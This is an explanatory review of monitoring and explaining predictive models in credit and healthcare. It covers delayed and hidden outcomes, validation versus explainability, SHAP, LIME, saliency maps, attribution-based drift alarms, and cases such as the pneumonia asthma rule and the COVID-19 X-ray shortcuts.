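Incident reports are a slower form of monitoring. A nurse, a customer or a soldier notices harm and reports it, and the maker or a regulator investigates, perhaps months later. Their great advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to measure. Kim and Doshi-Velez note that other monitoring usually requires this decision, so it can overlook a group that nobody expected the system to serve badly. But someone has to recognise a failure to report it, and a refused applicant cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it was a mistake. Reports also give no failure rate by themselves, because twelve complaints could come from 100 cases or from 100,000.

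### Outcomes that arrive late

The most direct check compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5 per cent over the next 12 months, about five should default, and the lender can count the defaults at the end. The same comparison can show whether drift matters. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* reports that every model it tested got worse between January 2017 and March 2019. The projected loss of usefulness up to 2030 was clinically insignificant for a model that combines many decision trees but significant for a neural network, a difference that statistics on the inputs alone could not have shown.

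A quality-assurance team usually tracks a running statistic and investigates when it crosses a limit. The team can act only as fast as the outcomes arrive. If a fault appears in an underwriting model in January, the full 12-month results for January's loans come in the following January. Du Pisanie and colleagues say that a typical South African bank can easily score 10,000 customers a month for a new product, so by then the model would have scored about 120,000 people. Some warning comes earlier, because banks often count three missed payments as a default and some borrowers miss their first three. But the early defaulters may differ from the later ones, and a few months of results can make a model look better or worse than it is.

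Medical outcomes often arrive sooner. In Kopanitsa's study, the shortest typical delay was one to three days, for the deterioration model, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for a model that supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics. Quick outcomes don't help if the team computes the wrong statistic from them. Many teams use the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't. For the deterioration model, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months. Over the same period the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but its predicted risks had become unreliable, and those risks determine which patients cross the threshold for an alert.

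Hospitals sometimes use a substitute for the true outcome that is available sooner. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, proposes comparing a model's output with the radiologist's final report. This comparison can be made within hours or days, but it measures agreement with a radiologist who may also be wrong. For models that predict something distant, such as death within six months, a hospital may have only input statistics to monitor for half a year.

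### Outcomes that the decision hides

Waiting longer does not help when the system's own decision has prevented the outcome. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans. Its model approves 9,000, of whom 4 per cent default, and refuses 1,000 self-employed applicants, of whom 950 would have repaid. The bank's records show the low default rate but not the 950 errors, because people who never got a loan can neither repay nor default.

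Researchers call these selective labels, since the bank learns the outcome only for the cases it selected. They distort testing as well as monitoring, because a bank tests its next model on old loans, which went only to applicants whom an earlier model or loan officer accepted. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that such a test overestimates a model's performance, because the accepted applicants are the ones who looked least risky. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels (2026)* constructs an extreme case in which everyone the model accepts has the same characteristics and the same good outcome. The measured error then keeps falling as the model becomes more extreme, regardless of everyone else's true outcomes. According to *Beyond the Training Distribution (2026)*, hidden labels can also make the relation between people's characteristics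 and their outcomes appear to drift when it has not changed.

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample from a lender, which is rare because random approval means knowingly making some bad loans. They also offer a cheaper method, which assigns each refused applicant a likely outcome, drawn at random according to prior beliefs about the risk, evaluates the model on all applicants, and repeats this many times. Their results suggest that a lender who used it to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8 per cent. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on the prior beliefs. If those come from an older model with the same bias against the self-employed, the method will tend to confirm that bias.

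In medicine, doctors act on a prediction and so change the outcome. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Say it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without extra care. Their doctors arrange early follow-up appointments, which prevent half of these returns, so 20 patients come back. A monitor who counts only those 20 will conclude that the model was right about 20 per cent of the flagged patients, when the true figure was 40 per cent. More effective follow-up would make the model look even worse. A bad model combined with follow-up that prevented no returns could also produce the 20 per cent figure.

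The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues mention that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model has labelled high-risk, in which case the prediction helps cause the readmission. The effect can also get into training data, as happened with a well-known pneumonia model.

Statisticians can correct for treatment if similar patients sometimes get it and sometimes don't. If doctors always follow the model, similar patients all get the same treatment, and there is no comparison group. A hospital could assign follow-up appointments at random, but few would randomise a treatment that might save a life. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a useful step before deployment, the silent trial, in which the model makes predictions on current patients but the clinical team doesn't see the predictions.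 The model therefore cannot affect outcomes until the hospital starts using it.

### Small groups inside a good average

Even when outcome data are complete and prompt, an average can hide a large rise in errors in a small group. If the error rate for a group that makes up 1 per cent of patients rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises only from 2 to 2.18 per cent. Similarly, when Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites in their X-ray data, scores averaged over all conditions moved by less than 3 per cent, while scores for single conditions were more sensitive.

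Monitoring each group separately gives weak evidence when the groups are small. Suppose a bank expects five defaults in a group of 100 borrowers and raises an alarm at ten or more. Chance alone would trigger this alarm about 3 per cent of the time. If the default rate really has doubled to 10 per cent, the bank will miss the change about 45 per cent of the time. A bank that watches 50 such groups should expect one or two false alarms at every review.

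Feng and colleagues note that monitoring the average is easy to interpret but can miss a failing group. A stricter check, which tests whether predicted risks are too extreme for any kind of patient, can react sooner, but it may raise an alarm over a tiny group or a fault that was there from the start. In either case, someone has to define the groups or choose the characteristics to compare, and the bank may not record any characteristic that identifies the group that matters.

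### The case for validation instead

Monitoring without explanations has gaps, but explanations aren't necessarily the way to fill them. Some writers argue that effort spent on explanations would do more good if it went into better validation. The ethicist Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without being sure why they work, while theories have often misled them. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In a passage quoted by *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, London argues that findings from rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories that supposedly explain them.

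On this view, a plausible explanation of a model could do as much harm as a plausible theory of cancer. Insisting on explanations may also push hospitals towards less accurate models, which miss diagnoses. London proposes that regulators confine each opaque system to the tasks on which developers have validated it, that developers compare it with standard care in trials, and that hospitals keep auditing it in use.

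Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also favour rigorous validation, but their argument is about the quality of explanations. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. They object to using them for a single patient, because a doctor often cannot tell whether a particular explanation is sensible and ends up relying on intuition.

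*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) extends the case to finance and criminal justice. It classifies systems by validity, meaning reliability and consistency, and by explainability. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel argue that a validated but opaque diagnostic tool can be fit for hospital use, while an explainable system that has not been fully validated belongs in development or in a regulator's controlled trial. They want validation before and after deployment, independent auditors, and liability for developers whose systems fail. They add that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

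This position is strong because safety work aims to reduce bad outcomes. Validation measures outcomes, while an explanation is at best indirect evidence about them. If a hospital can afford only a larger trial or an explanation tool, it will usually learn more from the trial about whether patients come to harm.

### Where validation runs out

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can use both evaluation and explanations. Thorough evaluation should be the default, and explanations can supplement it, for instance by letting developers discard a clinically implausible model before paying for a trial. They also doubt the analogy with drugs, since medicine already requires some understanding of complex tools. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that someone has to control.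 *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a further objection, that a drug's effect in a trial often carries over to ordinary practice, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. This objection supports revalidating a model at each hospital much more than it supports explaining the model.

A better reply is that the validation data can share the model's flaw. If radiologists see a model's output before writing their reports and come to defer to it, their reports will agree with the model even when it is wrong. Measured accuracy would then rise as the radiologists became less careful. Similarly, a bank that tests a new model on loans approved by the old one will not discover that both wrongly refuse the self-employed. More data of the same kind would only make the bank more confident in the wrong answer. An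 explanation could provide a separate clue, for example by showing that the model counts self-employment heavily against an applicant.

Other checks could also expose these faults. A second radiologist can read a sample of images without seeing the model's output, and a bank can approve some self-employed applicants at random. Both checks measure the error directly, so they are better evidence than an explanation when an institution can afford them. An explanation may still help the bank choose which applicants to sample.

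The reply is stronger where the validation data do not exist, as with the next recession or war. Suppose an underwriting model relies heavily on house prices, and its data cover only years when prices rose. A risk team that knows this can expect trouble when prices fall and reduce lending before the first default. The team would need a true account of the model and enough knowledge of housing to see the danger. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves leave the question of how far anyone can assess validity in changing systems to future research.

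How well the reply applies depends on the outcomes a system produces. It is weak against a model that forecasts how many beds a ward will need tomorrow, because the actual number is known the next day and the forecast hardly affects it. It applies to much of lending and to most of war. The ventilator model falls in between. If it recommends weaning a patient too early and the doctor agrees, the patient will struggle to breathe and the hospital will soon know. If it recommends waiting when the patient could already have breathed unaided, the patient stays on the machine, and nothing in the records shows that the advice was wrong.

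## Kinds of explanation and how they are made

The main kinds of explanation differ in scope and in the question they answer. Researchers call an explanation global if it describes how a model behaves in general and local if it covers a single output. Monitors mostly need global explanations, while operators mostly need local ones.

| Kind | Question it answers | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | What does the model do with any applicant? | Local and global |
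| Shapley attribution (SHAP) | How many points did each fact add to this applicant's predicted risk? | Local, but averages give a global picture |
| Local surrogate (LIME) | What simple formula does the model roughly follow for applicants like this one? | Local |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have got this applicant the loan? | Local |
| Saliency map | Which parts of this image affected the output most? | Local |
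| Similar past cases | Which earlier patients does the model treat as most like this one? | Mostly local |

An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, while the other kinds are usually post-hoc.

### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits a case decides the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. These rules are the whole model, so they explain both its general behaviour and each prediction.

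The list looks as if a person wrote it, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems that let it discard most lists without checking them. CORELS took less than a minute on these data, which came from one Florida county.

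An additive model scores each input separately and sums the scores. The simplest version is a points system like those doctors use. Another of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years from five yes-or-no items, four worth one point and one worth minus one. A total of 0 means a 27 per cent risk, 1 means 50 per cent and 2 means 73 per cent. In richer versions each input has its own curve, so a bank can plot the one for income and see whether a higher income ever counts against the applicant. A plain additive model can't represent two problems that together are worse than the sum of their scores, unless someone adds a term for that pair.

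Jia and colleagues caution that even models simple enough to be called interpretable become hard to follow when they have too many inputs, or inputs of very different kinds, as is common in healthcare.

### Shapley attributions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method that assigns each input a share of the model's output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the proceeds. It is among the methods that British financial firms use most, according to a survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

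Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default when it has neither an applicant's income nor their payment history. The prediction is 14 per cent with low income alone, 20 per cent with a missed payment alone, and 30 per cent with both. The explanation has to divide the 20-point rise from 10 to 30. If income comes first, it adds 4 points and the missed payment then adds 16. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 10 points and income then adds 10. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP takes the average:

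low income: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points

missed payment: (16 + 10) / 2 = 13 points

The shares sum to 20. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of other inputs, |S| is its size, v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are known, and the sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of adding up shares meets three conditions: the shares account for the whole prediction, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

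Even exact shares do not show interactions between inputs. In the example, the separate effects of 4 and 10 points account for only 14 of the 20 points. The other six arise from the combination, and the formula gives three to each input. A second model might predict 17 per cent for low income alone, 23 per cent for a missed payment alone and 30 per cent for both. That model has no interaction, yet its shares are also 7 and 13. The shares therefore do not reveal that the two models give different predictions for applicants with only one of these problems. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an extension that reports interactions separately, but 20 inputs have 190 pairs to inspect.

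The shares also come without reasons. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives the example of a mortality score of 4, which the software breaks down as 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. A doctor still doesn't know why any of those numbers is right, or why adding them makes medical sense.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other people and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over people who match the known facts. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and draws the missing values from everyone, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. But Lundberg and Lee's definition can give a share to an input the model never uses. If a model uses only missed payments, and people with low incomes miss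 more of them, then learning that someone has a low income raises the average prediction, so income gets a share. A monitor checking for discrimination needs to know which version the software computes.

The number of sets doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs have about a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample of sets. For models built from decision trees, a special algorithm can compute the shares exactly.

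SHAP also describes the model's output, not the causes of what happens to a patient. *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* gives this warning about its own model, in which a low platelet count raises the predicted risk of a clotting disorder. A transfusion that raised the count would lower the predicted risk, whether or not it treated the underlying disease.

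To explain the whole model from single cases, analysts usually average the size of each input's share, ignoring plus and minus signs so that opposite effects don't cancel. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a hospital study, uses SHAP to explain both predictions for individual patients and the model's overall behaviour. But the average can hide a fault. An input that moves the prediction by 20 points for only one patient in 100 averages 0.2 points, so it ranks below an input that moves everyone's prediction by a single point.

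### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. The software makes many altered copies of an applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the model's outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. A penalty keeps the formula short, and the formula's weights are the explanation.

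The result depends on how the software alters the copies and what it counts as close. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, under which the shares may not add up to the prediction. They derived a weighting that makes the same procedure return Shapley values. Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs can also explain the same applicant differently. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, left LIME out of their monitoring experiments because they could not have told a change in the data from a change in the random copies.

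A surrogate can also be global. An analyst runs the model on thousands of cases and fits a small decision tree to its outputs, which gives a readable but approximate account of the whole model.

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Counterfactuals can correct a natural misreading of Shapley shares, which is to assume that subtracting an input's share gives the prediction the model would make without it. Suppose the bank in the worked example refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent. Its applicant has a predicted risk of 30 per cent. Without the missed payment, the model would predict 14 per cent and the applicant would get the loan, whereas subtracting the missed payment's 13-point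 share gives 17 per cent and wrongly suggests another refusal. A higher income alone would reduce the risk only to 20 per cent, so the bank would still refuse the loan.

To find the smallest change, the software needs a common scale for unlike things, such as £5,000 of income and one missed payment. Somebody has to choose that scale and exclude changes the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. Counterfactuals suit a refused applicant better than someone monitoring the system, because the smallest change can differ from one applicant to the next.

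### Saliency maps and similar cases

An X-ray has too many pixels to list each one's share of the output, so software displays the shares as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A refinement, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image, turns it gradually into the real one, and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. If the baseline is entirely black, a pixel that is also black in the X-ray is given a share of zero, even when darkness is the sign of disease, as it can be with a collapsed lung. *TriGuard* (2025) therefore measures how much the map from a black baseline differs from the map from a blurred copy of the image.

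Rudin objects that a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the model does with them. In one of her examples, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "flute" in the same photograph look almost the same. A radiologist could likewise learn that the lower left lung drove the output without learning whether the model had responded to fluid or to a scar.

Explanations by example present cases from the training data. Jia and colleagues distinguish prototypes, which are typical cases that resemble the new one, from influential cases, which had a strong effect on the trained model and may be untypical. Doctors are used to comparing patients, so they may find examples easier to judge than numbers. However, the software measures similarity by the model's internal standard, so two patients might count as similar because the same scanner took their images. A doctor who saw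 only the images might not notice.

### Attributions as a monitoring signal

A bank that logs the Shapley shares for every applicant can monitor them the same way it monitors incomes. It keeps a reference set from the time of validation, compares each month's shares with it, and raises an alarm if the distribution changes. It can do this without waiting to see who defaults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, includes attribution analysis among the standard ways to detect problems.

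Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use a second model as the alarm. They train a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, the monitored model is using its inputs as before. Otherwise, the classifier's weights show which inputs are responsible for the difference.

In one test, the outcome depended on the product of two inputs. In the new data, each input had the same distribution as before, but the two had become slightly correlated. With 50,000 samples, tests on each input alone detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). Tests on the Shapley shares detected it (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷), because when a model multiplies two inputs, the share of each depends on both. Attributions also don't change when an input the model ignores drifts, which avoids a false alarm.

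The same classifier can compare groups of people instead of months. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes it as a test of equal treatment, which a model fails if its attributions for two social groups differ.

This method is limited, however, because the attributions of an unchanged model depend only on its inputs. In the earlier example of rising interest rates, neither attribution monitoring nor the population stability index would raise an alarm. Attribution monitoring is input monitoring that gives more weight to the inputs the model uses. This is an improvement, but the bank still has to count defaults.

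Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether attributions change early enough to be useful. They used models that classify networks, such as payments between accounts, and attributions that score each link. In their simulations, either of two patterns was enough for a correct answer. As the first pattern faded, the model came to rely on the second, and the attributions changed while the answers were still right. In four kinds of gradual drift, an alarm based on the attributions came a median of 8 to 14.5 batches, of 64 networks each, before the model's stated reliability broke down. For one of the four, the original measure reacted too late, and the alarm came early only after the researchers added a second measure.

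No warning came when both patterns disappeared at once. In one comparison, 12 of the 30 models had no adequate second pattern as a backup, and for those models the alarm typically came after the failure.

Szandala and Raczkowski also introduced a gradual change into real Bitcoin transaction data. The alarm came a median of 27 steps before errors rose, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. But no alarm came when a real darknet market shut down and the model began to miss illicit transactions. In the simulations, a statistic on the shape of the networks, which needs no explanation method, gave a longer warning than the main attribution measure when both were set to avoid false alarms. It also caught a harmful type of drift that the attribution measure missed in all 30 runs. The attribution measure had fewer false alarms on the Bitcoin data, however. A bank could reasonably run both, but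 these results are weak evidence for choosing attributions if it can run only one.

Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. Zafar and colleagues altered the age and race data in records used to predict reoffending. The share of people wrongly flagged in the protected group rose from 38 to 70 per cent, while SHAP's ranking of the main inputs stayed largely the same. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) followed a card-fraud detector through four successive periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, but the ranking of inputs changed little. Rankings are coarse, since an input's effect can double without changing its rank. These results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a dashboard that displays the top five inputs, but weaker evidence against testing the full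 distribution of the inputs' shares.

Zafar and colleagues also recommend monitoring a global surrogate tree, because it reacted to the drift in almost every experiment. But it also reacted when added noise barely changed the model's performance, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested for false alarms. *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* reports that SHAP values shifted two periods before accuracy fell. However, the shift came before the researchers had introduced any drift, so it can't have been a warning of that drift.

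Attributions may be more useful for finding the cause of a problem after another signal has indicated that one exists. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses them this way in supply-chain forecasting. They could also help a bank compare its old and retrained models. If the bank computes both models' attribution shares for the same applicants, any difference must come from the models. This might reveal that the new model relies on different inputs even though its test score is the same. In any case, the bank should compute new explanations after each retraining, because Ozechi found that the old model's explanations were 25 to 30 per cent less faithful to the new model than the new model's own.

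### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should replace opaque models used in high-stakes decisions rather than explain them.

1. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model fully would be the model, and people could use it instead.
2. An explanation of a model too complex to follow must therefore be wrong somewhere.
3. People can't tell which explanations are wrong, so they can't trust any of them, or the model.
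4. Interpretable models can do the same work with little or no loss of accuracy.

Institutions should therefore use interpretable models when the stakes are high.

The second premise fits surrogates well. A small decision tree that agrees with a model on 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the other 10 per cent. The premise fits counterfactuals less well, because a bank can check one by running the model again with the higher income. A counterfactual that passes this check is true, though it covers only that applicant. Exact Shapley shares are also correct but incomplete. The premise would be easier to defend if it were that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong or incomplete, but incompleteness is a weaker complaint, since doctors' explanations of their own diagnoses are incomplete too.

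Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that includes race could fit the scores well even if COMPAS never used race.

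The third premise is more convincing for operators than for monitors. An operator such as a judge with one defendant cannot tell whether the explanation is one of the wrong ones, but a monitor who reads thousands of explanations can tolerate some errors, provided they aren't all in the same direction. How often explanations are unfaithful has to be measured by experiment.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

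The argument then depends on the fourth premise. Rudin has good evidence for it in tabular data, meaning records with named fields such as income or age. The three-rule list above was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The longer COMPAS form also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

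Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. If a dataset allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin sees this variety as an opportunity for developers to choose a model they can read, whereas D'Amour and colleagues treated it as a danger.

In newer medical studies, simpler models are mostly only slightly less accurate. *Leveraging machine learning for duration of surgery prediction* compared a large ensemble of decision trees with ordinary linear regression. The average error for hip replacements was 12.60 minutes with the ensemble and 13.26 with regression, and for knee replacements it was 13.21 and 14.05. The simpler model's average error was therefore 40 to 50 seconds larger, which hardly matters to a hospital's schedule. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Complicated Appendicitis*, more complex methods didn't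 clearly beat a small logistic regression, a simple additive model. That study had only 152 patients, too few to rule out a real difference.

Even a small average loss of accuracy can affect many decisions. If a bank scores 120,000 applicants a year, losing half a percentage point of accuracy means 600 more wrong decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that advanced models can perform better while being harder to explain, and suggest that regulators may have to tolerate this where banks have adequate safeguards. Rudin argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit of a readable model. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models led the team to find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

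The case is weaker for images. Rudin's main example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks from which its designers derived it. The prototypes are part of the model's calculation, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But a neural network still computes how similar two heads are, and nobody can follow that step by hand. The design is therefore interpretable under Rudin's broad definition, which varies by field, but not under the stricter one used here. Its accuracy on birds also may not carry over to finding tumours or recognising camouflaged vehicles.

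The premise looks false for most of what people now want from language models. A simple word count may be enough to sort complaints into a few categories, but nobody has built a model that can summarise a patient's notes or carry out a task with many steps using a calculation that a person could follow in full.

Rudin's conclusion is therefore strongest for credit scoring and for clinical predictions from structured records, and weakest for target recognition and language models. Even where it holds, interpretable models take more expert time to build, and a company may earn less from a model that anyone can copy onto a card. Rudin proposes that regulators forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The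 milder rule is easier to defend because people would measure accuracy for each use instead of arguing about it in general.

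## Whether explanations reveal a model's faults

The third premise is that available explanations describe a model accurately enough to expose its faults. The best-known case supporting it began in the mid-1990s, when a large research project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the project's methods produced if-then rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

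The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients home without the care that had kept earlier ones alive.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers were sure that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it. They rejected the network anyway because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, it might have learned that pregnant women were safe to send home, if they had also received extra care. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

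### Why no test score could reveal the asthma fault

Suppose the held-out data contain 1,000 asthmatic patients.

1. These patients came from the same hospitals as the training data, so nearly all of them went to intensive care. Say 50 of them died, or 5 per cent, when the average for all pneumonia patients was 11 per cent.
2. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk for them is exactly right, and it scores better than a model that ignores asthma.
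3. Now suppose that 250 of them would have died at home. A doctor deciding whether to admit them needs to know that 25 per cent risk, but a model that predicts it is wrong by 20 percentage points on the held-out data.
4. The test therefore favours the dangerous model, and a larger test of the same kind would favour it more confidently.

Any score computed from these records has the same problem, because the records contain hardly any asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the model is faulty only as a guide to treatment, and is correct for an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care.

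For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few paired terms to data on 14,199 patients from the original project. Its AUROC on held-out patients was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two opaque models. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, they could delete the terms or redraw their curves.

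The readers formed these suspicions by examining the model, but only because they knew some medicine. The curve for age also jumps at 67 and at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement explains the first jump, and whether the second reflects how doctors treat the very old or is an accident of how the model was fitted, but they can't tell from the model alone.

The case is strong evidence that reading a model can expose a fault that testing misses. But this model was interpretable, so nobody had to check whether an explanation described it accurately.

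### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Post-hoc explanations also have a good example in their favour. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach of several published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The 408 X-rays with the disease came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital, so a model could use any visible difference between the two sources as a shortcut. The copied models did well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of their performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

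Saliency maps suggested why, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added by the publishers, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the side markers affected the model's output by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 in the other. When the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, almost none had as large an effect.

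The poor results in Spain had already shown that something was wrong, so the maps helped to find the cause. DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations are also needed to detect faults, because some shortcuts keep working at a new hospital and testing there cannot detect them. Their models relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between sick and healthy patients in a similar way in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

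### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines an explanation of an image model as faithful if it identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no others. The definition extends to other models by replacing "region" with "input". An explanation is plausible if it looks reasonable to the person reading it.

The asthma rule exposed a fault because it was faithful to the model but implausible to doctors. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a fault. For example, a map that highlights the lungs would reassure a radiologist even if the model had used the side marker. Asking doctors whether explanations look sensible measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so it can favour methods that hide faults.

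Faithfulness is harder to measure, because there is usually no true explanation to compare with. Testers often delete the regions that a map marks as important and check whether the model's confidence falls. But an image with blacked-out regions is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower confidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that the result also depends on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted diagnosis or the correct one.

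Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can themselves fail. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tried three measures of faithfulness on a perfect explanation and then on increasingly random ones. Only the measure the paper proposed gave steadily worse scores as the explanations became more random.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A simpler check is to damage the model. If a saliency map shows what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct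 labels.

Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM, a popular method, passed the test. Two other methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. A map of a bird made by either method looks convincing because it shows a bird, but it would look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

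With integrated gradients, randomising the network's top layers scrambled the signs of the pixels' attributions almost at once, but the bird's outline stayed visible. Anyone who looked only at the picture could have mistaken the randomised network's map for that of a working one.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object, every reasonable map will highlight it, whatever the network has learned. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the answer, guided backpropagation also passed the checks. The case against that method is therefore weaker than it first seemed, but the warning about judging maps by eye still holds.

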